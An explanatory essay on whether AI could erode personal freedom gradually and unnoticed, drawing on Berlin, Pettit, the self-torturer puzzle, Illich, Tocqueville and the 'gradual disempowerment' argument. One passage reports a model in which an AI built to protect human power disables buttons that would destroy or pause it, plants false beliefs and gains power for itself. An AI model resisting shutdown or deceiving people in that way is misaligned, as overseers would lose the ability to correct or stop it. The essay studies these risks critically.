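# Whether AI will erode personal freedom before people notice, and whether society is prepared

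## What freedom means here, and what can be lost

Personal freedom is the extent to which people can decide how to live and act on those decisions. In the 2020s, companies and governments have built artificial intelligence (AI) into many of the tools people use to make such decisions, including those for search, shopping, banking, job applications, medical advice and public services. Most of these systems make some choice easier, and some now act for their users by sending messages, buying things or filling in forms. Philosophers, social scientists and AI researchers have asked whether this help could leave people with less control over their lives, and whether anyone would notice before the change became permanent.

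The argument that AI could erode freedom before people notice is roughly this. People hand tasks and decisions to AI systems because the systems are quick, cheap and often better at the work. Each handover is small and makes sense by itself. But doing without AI gets harder as people lose skills they no longer practise, shops and offices close counters that few customers visit, and banks, employers and public agencies begin to assume that everyone has an AI system to deal with them. Because no single step takes much away, nobody has a clear occasion to object, and people come to want what is still on offer. By the time the loss is plain, nobody is willing to do what going back would require.

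### The four claims

Four separate claims make up this argument, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

Narrowing is the claim that people have fewer options than before. Evidence for it would include ways of doing ordinary things that have disappeared, or that still exist on paper but that people can no longer use because they lack the skill or the nearest office is two hours away. The claim fails if AI adds more options than it removes. AI does add some. A person who cannot read the language of a tax form can now get an explanation of it in seconds, and a study that counted only closed service counters would miss this. A fair test compares all the options that the same people had at two dates. It also includes who gained and who lost, since a better average can hide a group that ended up with very few options.

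Gradualness is the claim that freedom is lost in small steps. A long series of minor changes, none of which caused most of the loss, would support it. A law that abolished an option overnight would count against it, even if people lost a lot of freedom, since the argument is that nobody resists because each step is small.

Unawareness, meaning that people do not notice the loss in time, is harder to test because asking people about a loss draws their attention to it. The best evidence would be a measured loss among people who believe nothing has changed. Even honest reports can mislead because of adaptive preferences, which form when people stop wanting options they no longer have. Somebody who has not driven for ten years and no longer wants to will report no loss. Complaints, refusals and campaigns that start while the old ways still work would count against unawareness. So would evidence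 that people had noticed the loss, weighed it and accepted it.

Irreversibility is the claim that people cannot undo the change. Few changes are strictly impossible to undo, so in practice the claim is about how hard undoing them would be. Evidence for it would include skills that do not return with practice, institutions that nobody reopens, and leaving becoming harder each year. Every option that people have managed to restore is evidence against it. Irreversibility is difficult to judge early. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that short-term adjustment to a new tool can look much like a lasting change.

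Unawareness and irreversibility are linked, because noticing a loss of freedom "in time" means noticing it while it is still practical to reverse. A society is therefore prepared to the extent that it can both detect a loss and reverse it. If it can do both, such a loss is an ordinary problem, like those that voters, customers and courts deal with every year.

### Three concepts of freedom

Whether freedom has narrowed depends on how one defines it. *Two Concepts of Liberty*, by the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1958), described a "negative" kind, "the area within which a man can act unobstructed by others". Freedom in this sense is non-interference, so people are free to the extent that nobody stops them from doing what they might choose. Berlin distinguished this from ability, since someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air is not unfree for that reason.

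Poverty is a harder case. Berlin argues that a man too poor to buy a loaf of bread lacks freedom, and not merely money, only if other people's arrangements explain his poverty, whether or not they intended the result. He wavers on intent, having written a few lines earlier that coercion has to be deliberate. Suppose that a bank closes its last branch in a town because most customers now use an AI assistant on their phones. Nobody has forbidden the other customers anything. On Berlin's test, people can call the closure a loss of freedom if they blame the bank's arrangements, but will see it as an inconvenience if they attribute it to technical progress.

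Freedom as non-interference depends on how far others leave a person alone, regardless of who they are or what they could do later. Berlin accepted that a liberal-minded despot could therefore allow his subjects a great deal of liberty. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit disagreed, above all in his book *Republicanism* (1997). A slave with a kind master may go where he likes, but only with the master's permission, so he has every reason to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit therefore defined freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. On this view, a law can restrict people without dominating them, as long as they can contest and control the government that makes it.

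Berlin's second concept, "positive" liberty, starts from the wish to be one's own master. Much current writing on AI discusses a similar idea, which it calls autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule and divide it into authenticity and agency, both of which depend on competence. Authenticity means that people's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Competence covers understanding, planning and self-regulation, which a person needs to endorse a choice on informed grounds and to carry it out well.

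Berlin distrusted positive liberty because rulers who claim to know a subject's "real" self can ignore what the subject asks for and call the result freedom. The warning applies both to an AI system that overrides a user's request for the sake of what the user truly wants and to a regulator who would take away convenient tools to protect people's autonomy.

A single AI assistant can affect freedom differently under each of the three concepts. A woman might let an assistant read her post, compare insurers, pay her bills and draft her letters, while she remains able to overrule it whenever she likes. By the standard of non-interference she has lost nothing, and she has more free time. But if the company behind the assistant can change the terms or suspend her account without giving a reason that she could challenge, she depends on its permission, even if it behaves impeccably for twenty years.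 Her authenticity suffers if the assistant shows her only three of forty insurers, picked for the commission they pay, and she comes to think of those three as her own preference. Her competence suffers if after five years she can no longer understand an insurance policy by herself.

These losses don't always occur together, as changing one detail at a time shows. If the assistant ran on her own computer, using a model that no company could withdraw, the domination would end, but her ability to read a policy would keep declining. If the account stayed with the company, but the assistant explained each clause and asked her to decide, she would become more competent under the same domination. A government that banned such assistants would interfere with her, but might well improve her skills.

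An observer who looked only for interference would find no loss at any point in this story. This makes it somewhat plausible that people would not notice the loss, since an explicit ban or threat is probably the easiest kind to recognise. With the wider concepts of freedom, however, it is easy to mistake every dependence for a loss. Everyone depends on bakers and electricians, and a man who hires an accountant has not given up self-rule. His freedom depends on whether he could hire someone else or take the work back, and on how much else he would lose if he did.

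### Degrees of freedom

In engineering, the degrees of freedom of a mechanism are the independent quantities needed to specify its position. A rigid body floating in space has six, three for location and three for orientation, while a door on its hinges has one, the angle at which it stands. Statisticians use the term similarly. If five numbers must average ten, only four can vary freely, because those four determine the fifth. By analogy, a person's degrees of freedom are the things they can still vary independently of one another. An employee whose house and visa both come with the job has a single decision to make about all three, while a colleague without those ties can decide each separately.

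Suppose a person can pay by cash, card or phone, travel by bus, taxi or a ride booked through an app, and apply for a public service in person, by post or online. Any of these options can be combined with any other, one from each activity, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Bits are a convenient unit for such counts, because one bit is a choice between two possibilities and the bits of independent choices add up. The 27 combinations amount to log2(27) = 4.75 bits. If all three activities then run through one phone account, with two ways of doing each, 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations remain, or 3 bits. The person has lost one option in three for each activity, which many people would accept for the convenience.

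The larger change is that the options now fail together. Under the old arrangement, the person would still have 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations if a bank cancelled their card, whereas under the new one a single suspended account leaves none. To use invented odds, if each old way of paying is unavailable one day in a hundred, independently of the others, the person will be unable to pay at all on about one day in a million. If the phone account is unavailable one day in a hundred, the person will be unable to pay, travel or apply that often.

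All three activities now depend on one condition that somebody else controls, though this doesn't show on an ordinary day. The person can still choose whether to do each one separately, and a survey of their options would show all eight combinations available. But whoever can suspend the account has power over all three activities without ever using it, which is domination in Pettit's sense. A fallback, meaning a working way of doing the same thing without the system, would end the dependence even if it were as slow as cash and a post office. Someone would have to pay to keep it open for the few people who use it daily.

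### Formal measures of freedom

Counting combinations treats all options as equal. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that three rules for comparing menus of options lead to this way of measuring freedom of choice. The first is that all menus with a single option offer the same freedom. The second is that a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more. The only ranking that satisfies all three rules orders menus by their number of options. It ignores what the options are worth, so a choice among ten brands of soap counts as more freedom than a choice among nine careers.

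Berlin had seen the difficulty three decades earlier. He wrote in a note to the lecture that possibilities of action are not separate objects like apples, and that their number is only one of five things that determine how free a person is. The others are how easy each possibility is to realise, how important it is in the person's plan of life, how far people deliberately open or close it, and how much society values it. Berlin doubted that anyone could combine these on a single scale. He still thought rough comparisons were sound, and was confident that the average subject of the King of Sweden was freer than the average citizen of communist Romania.

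Computer scientists came to the problem from another side, looking for a general goal that an artificial agent could pursue in any environment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed that an agent should seek situations in which its actions make the most difference. The number of available actions is a poor guide to this, because different actions may have the same result and the same action may have different results. They turned instead to information theory and treated the agent's actions as a message that the world passes on to the agent's own sensors some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information that the later sensor reading S could carry about the actions A:

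E = max I(A; S), taken over all ways of choosing the actions.

It is measured in bits, and it is zero when the agent's actions don't affect what the agent will sense. In a world without chance, it equals log2 of the number of results the agent can tell apart, so three buttons that open the same form count as one result.

Empowerment measures only the control that an agent can perceive, so a person could lose influence over something out of sight, such as how an agency ranks their file, with no change in the score. It also ignores how much that control is worth, just as counting does. Klyubin and colleagues noted that an agent living in the dark would keep the ability to produce a flash of light it could see, whether or not the flash was useful.

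*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which maximising a person's empowerment stops them from reaching their goal. The person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to reach it, and a robot decides which controls will respond. The robot can block the goals and leave the person seven switches that do nothing useful. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight choices per step and 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps. If the robot instead freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals with certainty, empowerment is only 3.70 bits. A machine built to maximise human empowerment would therefore choose the useless switches. An app with many settings but no way to reach a human being has a similar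 flaw.

A measure that starts from goals avoids this result. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that AI systems should preserve and increase human power, defined as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. For each goal g that a person might have, the system estimates C(g), the probability that the person would reach it if he or she tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

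I = log2 Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ is a number greater than 1. Someone who can reach any one of k goals for certain has log2(k) bits. The exponent rewards reliability: with ζ = 2, the value that the two authors favour, two certain goals are worth 1 bit and four goals at even odds are worth nothing. The system does not need to know which goal the person actually has. When it adds up power across a population it gives most weight to those who have least, and at one setting no gain to three other people, each starting with 1 bit, can make up for taking away somebody's last bit.

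Heitzig and Potham conclude from small mathematical models that such a system would keep its menus to a manageable size and ask for confirmation before an irreversible step. They have not yet tested it on people. The phone account exposes a gap in the measure of individual power, which is calculated one goal at a time. If each of the eight combinations is 99 per cent certain, the score is log2(8 × 0.99²) = 2.97 bits, whether the eight would fail together or separately. The long-term version of the measure can register the difference, because it covers many possible futures and penalises those in which people have little power. Even so, Heitzig and Potham expect that designers would need an extra mechanism to make the system reduce people's dependence on it. One option is to have the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even minimising human power.

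Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge possible side effects. The system might give people false beliefs about one another where that would help them coordinate. It might gain more power for itself than for the people it serves, for instance through research findings that only it can understand. It might also shift power from some people to others or from one period to another. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether these are faults, since the system would do such things only when total human power increased by their measure.

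The off switch is the most awkward case. In the paper's model, the system usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves a pause button working, but one exception is when people could do much less without the system than with it. The more people relied on such a system, the stronger its reason would be to stop them from switching it off, so an objective meant to protect human power would help make their dependence permanent.

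## Philosophical arguments that small voluntary steps can end in lost freedom

People could become dependent on machines through choices they make freely and for good reasons. There might then be no definite event to object to, such as a machine disabling its own off switch. Philosophers, economists and social critics have described several ways this might happen, most of them long before chatbots were in use.

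### Small costs that add up

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) presents the best-known example, a thought experiment about a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0, where it is off, to 1,000, where the pain is excruciating. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he can compare the settings, and then he must either stay where he is or move up by one in return for $10,000. He can never move back down.

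Quinn's argument has three premises. The man wants more money and less pain. At each step he gains $10,000 for a pain he can't tell from the one he already had, so he has good reason to accept. Yet above some setting he would rather be poor and free of pain than keep any sum of money. So by taking only steps he had good reason to take, he can end up in agony with $10 million he would gladly give back. Quinn thought most people resemble this man. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes a passage in which he mentions eating, smoking and idleness, where one more bite, puff or hour makes no visible difference but very many do.

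A person who delegates one more task to an AI system is in a similar position if the time saved is obvious, the loss of skill or independence is too small to notice, and the step cannot be reversed. Quinn stipulates that the man can never turn the dial back down. If the man could do so and keep his earnings, he would collect the full $10 million and switch the device off. The puzzle is therefore a warning about freedom only where the loss is also hard to reverse.

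Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argued that Quinn was wrong because the steps can't all be imperceptible in the sense he needs. Suppose the man first tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He describes the lowest and highest settings differently, so the frequencies of his descriptions must change somewhere in between. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and the next 96 per cent of the time. He can't feel this difference on any single occasion, but it is evidence that the higher setting hurts more on average. He should weigh that extra pain against the money, which eventually will not be worth it. For someone who relies on AI, the equivalent would be a record of how well they do without it, which could reveal a decline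 too slow to feel.

The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2016) reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. If the total harm from a hundred increases in pain outweighs the total benefit of a hundred payments, then the average increase is worse than the average payment is good, so at least one of the steps must be a mistake.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argue that no single step has to be a mistake. They imagine that each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. Every decision to smoke then weighs the same pleasure against the same risk, so there is no particular cigarette at which smoking becomes a bad choice. If the chance were one in a thousand, an invented figure, someone who smoked 1,000 cigarettes would have a 63 per cent chance of cancer. Under standard theories of rational choice, a person with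 stable preferences should either always smoke or never smoke. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible, since it seems perfectly sensible to smoke a few and then stop.

Their own solution is that some goals depend on what people do over a long period rather than at any one moment. Reading one more newspaper article never stops a writer from finishing a book, but a writer who always reads one more will not finish. Similarly, the self-torturer wants enough money and a life fairly free of pain, so he has to stop at one of the many acceptable points. If he goes too far, his conduct as a whole is irrational even though no single step was.

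Quinn thought that the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, and the American philosopher Michael Bratman later defended a similar view. Tenenbaum and Raffman disagree, arguing that someone who planned to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 has more money and a pain that feels the same, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. Bratman feared that a man who broke his plan once would continue to the highest setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person would still stop in time, though they allow that some people may be able to stop only at a point they have planned. People who set a daily limit on their screen time presumably suspect that they need a planned stopping point.

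Philosophers have not settled the dispute. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both the planning solution and Tenenbaum and Raffman's incomplete. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, suspects that the puzzle is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which a heap never seems to stop being a heap when one grain is removed. If so, the puzzle gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

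The case most relevant to freedom is a variant that Tenenbaum and Raffman call the amnesiac self-torturer. At each step, this man has forgotten the earlier ones, believes his pain comes from an accident, and expects no further offers. He seems entirely rational, yet he ends in agony. The original self-torturer can stop in time because he knows he is in a series of choices. Someone who uses one AI tool for tax forms and, a year later, another for letters to the doctor may not connect the two decisions. Reasoning carefully about each one would not help them unless they also saw the whole series.

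Quinn's self-torturer can stop by himself. In the 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", the American economist Alfred Kahn described a loss that no individual could have prevented. Ithaca, New York, had a passenger railway that ran in all weathers but was slow and uncomfortable, so people travelled by car, bus or plane when they could. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that the railway closed the line in May 1959 because it earned too little, to the dismay of commuters.

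Kahn's explanation was that travellers and the railway faced different choices. Each traveller chose between the train and the car for one journey, assuming the train would still be there next time, and no single ticket purchase could determine whether it would. The railway made one large decision, whether to keep the service, based on all the tickets sold. Travellers could therefore lose a service they would have voted to keep. In a passage that Futility Closet quotes, Kahn blames the narrow terms on which consumers get to choose.

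He also proposed a test in which each resident asks how much he or she would have pledged every year to keep the service available. Suppose that 10,000 residents each spend $10 a year on tickets but would pay $25 to know that they could take the train in a snowstorm. The railway earns $100,000 from a service worth $250,000 to them. If the service costs $200,000 to run, the line closes even though residents would have been willing to cover the cost. But if it costs $300,000, the railway is right to close it, even if people are sorry to lose it. The strongest reply to Kahn is therefore that regret alone doesn't show that people made a bad trade. His evidence that Ithaca had lost something worth its cost came from asking himself what he would have paid.

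The Ithaca case is only partly an example of gradual, unnoticed loss. The travellers' decisions were small, and none of the travellers had reason to think that a particular car journey endangered the railway. But the closure was a single public event that people noticed immediately, and someone with enough money could have reopened the line.

### Options that become requirements

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and critic of industrial society, thought a successful technology could change its surroundings until people could not manage without it. He considered this worse than losing one option, such as a railway. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he calls it a radical monopoly and contrasts it with an ordinary one. If one company sold all the soft drinks in a country, thirsty people could still drink water. The monopoly would become radical only if they had no real alternative to the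 company's drink.

Illich's main example is the car. The first drivers could go farther and faster than their neighbours, who could still walk wherever they had walked before. As more people drove, cities built highways through populated areas and spread out, so people had to travel farther to the places they needed to reach. Walking became slow, unpleasant or impossible, and people who would have preferred to walk had to drive. No law required them to, and being able to choose between a Ford and a Chevrolet did not give them back the option of walking.

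The general argument is that a tool first gives its users an advantage, and other people then rearrange streets, prices and expectations to suit those users. Doing without the tool becomes harder than it was before the tool existed, so even people who never wanted it have to use it. Illich (1973) estimated in *Energy and Equity* that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, to travel about 7,500 miles, an average of less than five miles an hour.

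AI could have a similar effect on job applications. Suppose applicants start using it to write their letters, and each applies for twenty jobs in the time one application used to take. Employers can no longer read all the letters, so they use AI to sort them, and the software favours the polished style that other software produces. Somebody who writes a single careful letter without AI is now worse off than before, even though each applicant and employer acted sensibly.

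Illich believed that people usually discover a radical monopoly too late. "Many more people are against cars than are against driving them," he wrote. Drivers think that one car makes no difference, and they don't feel unfree when they drive. By the time they want an alternative, the roads have been built and they have forgotten how to live without cars. The Collingridge dilemma, a later and more general form of this worry, concerns the difficulty of controlling a technology early enough.

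His account of funerals in Mexico gives a more specific order of events. A generation earlier, families had done everything themselves except dig the grave and bless the body. The first undertakers struggled to find clients because people still knew how to bury their dead. During the 1960s, funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and sold packages that included the coffin, the service and embalming. Legislators then began to make undertakers' services compulsory. People could hardly have missed that last step, so this case is only partly one of gradual loss. But by then many families had presumably stopped practising the skills that would have given them a reason to resist.

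A darker version appeared in *Wired* in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, reprinted a passage on dependence in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

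Kaczynski supposes that machines will do everything better than people can. He expects people to let machines make more and more of their decisions because the results are better, rather than deliberately handing over power or having machines seize it. Meanwhile, society becomes so complex that nobody could make those decisions without machines. Switching them off would then amount to suicide, so people would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. The gradual disempowerment thesis, which holds that people lose influence over society as AI replaces their participation, is a similar but more developed argument.

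Kaczynski's argument is weakest where it moves from depending on machines to having to obey them. Large cities already depend on electricity so heavily that a long blackout would kill people. Yet engineers understand the grid, governments regulate the companies that run it, and customers can take those companies to court. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if nobody understands the machines' decisions well enough to correct them. That assumption is much less doubtful for advanced AI than for power stations.

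A different objection to Illich is that technologies like the car also create choices that nobody had before. He accepted that better transport ought to offer greater range, more comfort and more opportunities for disabled people, but claimed that motor traffic had so far done the reverse. This is hard to believe in the case of someone who can't walk far and now visits friends in the next town. Cheap air travel is another example. Kahn later led the deregulation of American airlines as chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, and Cato Institute's *Alfred Kahn, 1917-2010* gives him much of the credit for a $100 return fare from Washington to Massachusetts. The writer recalls that such a trip would have been an unthinkable luxury in his youth.

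Illich's argument therefore shows that a new option can make old ones harder to use, and that the people who gain may not be the people who lose. It can't show that people have fewer options overall. A driver can reach jobs thirty miles away, while a twelve-year-old or a blind man can no longer reach a shop. Even the driver, who has more places to go than his grandfather had, may need a car and a licence to get to any of them.

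### Comfort and inattention

Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis. Kurzweil had predicted that people would merge with robots, and Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He seemed at peace with this, but other writers have treated getting used to gradual change as the main danger.

In 1840, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville described in *Democracy in America* the sort of despotism he thought democratic nations had to fear. He expected citizens to be equal, isolated from one another and absorbed in private comforts. He imagined "an immense and tutelary power" above them that would provide for their needs, manage their affairs, and cover society with small, detailed rules that bent people's wills without breaking them. Liberty Fund's *Tocqueville on the form of despotism the government would assume* describes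 the result as a fairly mild tyranny that keeps some of the "external forms of liberty", and compares the government to a shepherd and the people to timid animals.

Tocqueville argued that comfort leads to lost freedom by weakening people's habit of making decisions. People learn to govern themselves mainly by settling small matters. If officials settle these for them, they lose that habit and are unlikely to choose their rulers well. They may still vote, but an election every few years is too little practice to maintain their judgement.

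Cosmos Institute's *The Machine Stops* applies this argument to AI and warns that people's ability to recognise and resist the threat may fade before they realise what they have lost. The institute, which promotes human autonomy in AI, worries about recommendation systems and also about regulators who might become people's guardians themselves. It estimates that recommendation systems mediate about a fifth of people's waking lives, assuming that people spend five hours a day on social media, video and music and that recommendations steer two-thirds of that time. This is a rough measure of exposure to recommendations, and a person may still be free while listening to a song that software suggested.

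History since 1840 also gives some reason to doubt Tocqueville. Governments in western Europe and North America have taken over far more of people's affairs than he had seen, including pensions, schooling and health insurance. Meanwhile, they extended the vote to women and the poor, and citizens organised mass movements to demand it. Public provision can also reduce domination, since a widow with a pension doesn't have to please the relatives who would otherwise support her. If losing practice in small matters does destroy political judgement, the process must be slower than he feared, or other kinds of practice must make up for it.

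The American political theorist Langdon Winner emphasized inattention more than comfort. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) he described "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking, in which people accept new ways of life without considering them. He thought people see a technology as a tool they pick up, use and put down. Engineers focus on making it and users on whether it works, and neither group thinks much about how it will change work, cities and family life once everyone has it.

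People have nevertheless argued fiercely about some technologies, including nuclear power. One likely reason is that a reactor needs a site and a licence, so opponents have a place to gather and a decision to contest. They have neither when a writing assistant arrives in a software update. Winner's claim is more plausible for technologies that arrive this way than for technology in general.

In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger describe how acceptance builds up, a process they call "techno-social engineering creep". One of their examples is the "I agree" button under a website's terms. Nobody has time to read all such terms and nobody can negotiate them, so it is reasonable to click at once. After thousands of clicks, people respond to a contract as automatically as a simple machine responds to a signal, and they may carry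 the habit over to other requests. Experiments would need to test whether they do, since someone who accepts a website's terms without reading them may still read a mortgage contract line by line.

The Irish philosopher John Danaher writes about "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, in which software uses data about people to decide or influence what they can do. His essay *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (2020) argues that such systems can both liberate and enslave. A filter may help someone who would otherwise be overwhelmed by thousands of options. But Danaher has also described "algorithmic micro-domination", in which many systems each hold a small arbitrary power over the same person. One sets her credit limit, another allocates her shifts and a third ranks her rental application. She might not mind any one of these powers alone, but together they can leave her constantly trying to satisfy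 systems she can't question. Quinn's reasoning about pain also applies here, with domination as the harm that grows.

### Losses that people do not feel

*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the Norwegian philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster, offers an explanation of why people might never complain. Its title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster argued that people form such adaptive preferences without intending to, because wanting less relieves their frustration. He distinguished this from the deliberate effort of a monk or a Stoic to want less.

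Contentment is poor evidence that people have kept their freedom, because their preferences can adapt to their constraints. If freedom meant being able to do whatever one wants, a jailer could free his prisoners by making them stop wanting to leave, which is absurd. Strong Towns' *3 Takeaways From Ivan Illich's Critique of Cars* quotes Illich making a similar point about the car passenger, who "has lost the power to conceive of himself outside the passenger role".

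Contentment doesn't show that people have lost freedom either. Most people adjust some of their wants to what is possible, and a fifty-year-old who no longer hopes to be a concert pianist is probably wiser for it. Telling satisfied people that their satisfaction isn't really theirs also carries the political danger that Berlin saw in positive liberty.

Elster gave two ways to tell adaptation from a free change of mind. If people can still take an option but choose not to, necessity has not shaped their preference. If their old preference comes back when a lost option returns, they had only adapted to its absence. A preference that people formed by trying both alternatives should last even when the lost option returns.

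Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, apply a similar idea to AI. They propose that people who delegate more and more may reach a final state called "preference inversion", in which they experience dependence as a preference. A person is in this state only when they prefer to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard, and discount or deny the loss.

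As Margondai and colleagues use the term, a driver who prefers satellite navigation has an inverted preference only if he cannot find his way with a map but insists that he can. If he can still use a map and chooses the device because it is quicker, they call his choice rational delegation. They say the same if he admits he cannot use a map but thinks never getting lost is worth it. Their paper is theoretical and has no data on how many people are in each group.

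Margondai and colleagues also discuss the objection that people have long had such fears about new technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and people later had similar fears about printing, calculators and search engines. None of these caused the collapse critics had predicted. Margondai and colleagues reply that AI can replace judgement itself, whereas a calculator replaces only arithmetic. They add that companies design AI products to maximise use and that these products adapt to each user. The point about design applies equally to television, which broadcasters have always designed to keep people watching. Adaptation to each user is a clearer difference, though they acknowledge that it doesn't apply to systems that retain nothing about their users.

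Claims that people have lost freedom without feeling it are hard to refute. If people complain, a critic can say they have lost something, and if they don't, the critic can say they have lost even the ability to notice. A theory that fits either reaction doesn't explain why people have one rather than the other. The three conditions are an improvement because two of them, inability and denial, can be measured.

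Suppose a hundred people have let an AI system write all their official letters for three years. A researcher could ask each person whether they could still write an adequate appeal against a parking fine, and then have them write one without help. If 80 say yes and 78 succeed, there is no hidden loss of this skill. If 80 say yes and only 30 succeed, at least 50 people wrongly believe they have the skill, though it would take an earlier test or a comparison group to show that they once had it. If 30 say yes and the same 30 succeed, the group may have lost much of its ability, but its members know it.

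A further test would be to help people regain the skill of writing letters. After a few weeks of practice, those who had merely adapted to losing it should want to write more of their own letters. If people can write well again and still prefer to delegate, the best explanation is that they like delegating. A critic who insisted that this preference must be adaptive too would leave no observation that could count against the theory. It would also help to ask people, before they start using a system, which losses they would mind, because their later answers may reflect what they have become used to.

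Margondai and colleagues also predict that people will keep most of their unaided ability up to a certain amount of delegation and then lose it sharply. A steady decline would be evidence against this threshold. Researchers would have to follow individuals to test it, because if ten people each declined suddenly but at different times, their average would fall smoothly. Margondai and colleagues expect people to relearn a lost ability faster than they first learned it, but a doctor or pilot may need it immediately.

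### When delegation is an exercise of freedom

Delegating a decision doesn't always reduce freedom. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) as the capacity to reflect on one's wants and accept or change them. A person with that capacity may decide to follow a doctor's orders or let a friend plan a holiday. Someone who had to do everything alone would have less time for what they care about.

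People have always relied on choices that others made. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy* points out that laws, schools and markets all make some decisions easier and others harder. It also cites the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. A critic of AI who objected to every influence on people's choices would also have to object to traffic lights and dictionaries.

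The same essay sorts technologies by what they do to human judgement. Some extend it, and some arrange the options people choose from. Others imitate judgement by offering ready-made answers, and the most worrying replace it by acting on their own. Replacement concerns the institute because people learn to deliberate by deliberating. It concedes that airline pilots still know how to fly although the autopilot does much of the work. But pilots keep this ability partly because regulators require them to train and pass regular tests, which no one requires of a person whose assistant handles all their correspondence.

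Whether people stay free when they delegate depends less on how much they delegate than on whether they can understand the arrangement and leave it. Suppose two men each let an AI assistant manage all their money. One reads the monthly summary, understands it, and could move to another provider or a bank branch in an afternoon. The other can't follow the summary, his records are in a format no competitor can read, and his landlord accepts payments only through the assistant. Both have the legal right to cancel tomorrow, but only the first could do so without great difficulty, and only he could tell whether he had a reason to.

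To withdraw from an arrangement, a person must be able to judge how well it works, have an alternative, and be able to bear the burden of leaving. People can protect part of this ability themselves, for instance by doing the accounts by hand twice a year, but they have little control over the rest. If the first man's neighbours stop visiting the bank and it closes the branch, he will find it harder to stop delegating, although he has done nothing differently.

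In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which people sell themselves into slavery, because in that single act they would give up all future use of the freedom that entitled them to choose. The rule works because a court can refuse to enforce the contract. Someone who becomes dependent through many small agreements has signed no such contract, and could cancel almost any one of those agreements if the others did not exist.

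## The social argument: people lose influence when they are no longer needed

Being able to leave also protects people who stay, because anyone who would lose by their leaving has a reason to treat them well. An employer listens to workers who are hard to replace, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes loses revenue when they stop working. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that AI could remove this protection from nearly everyone without anybody planning it. The machine-learning conference ICML later accepted a version as a position paper, and by October 2026 CBS News had covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

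The paper is about people's collective influence over the economy, culture and the state. A person can be free without much of that influence. But individual freedom depends on rights, and rights depend on powerful people and organisations having reasons to respect them.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think that people keep institutions working for them both deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and as a side effect of being needed. Companies, armies and ministries can't function without human work and thought, so those in charge have to keep people fed, trained and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues consider this side effect more important than the deliberate methods, and easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

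People influence the economy through the wages they earn and spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. Companies sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people with others. If AI could do nearly all mental work more cheaply than people, most people would lose the income that gives companies a reason to supply what they want.

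Culture has depended on people too, since a belief or custom survives only if somebody holds it and passes it on. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, discussed this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. His extreme example was the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex and no longer exists. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep spreading ideas that harm people, because those ideas would no longer disappear with the people who held them.

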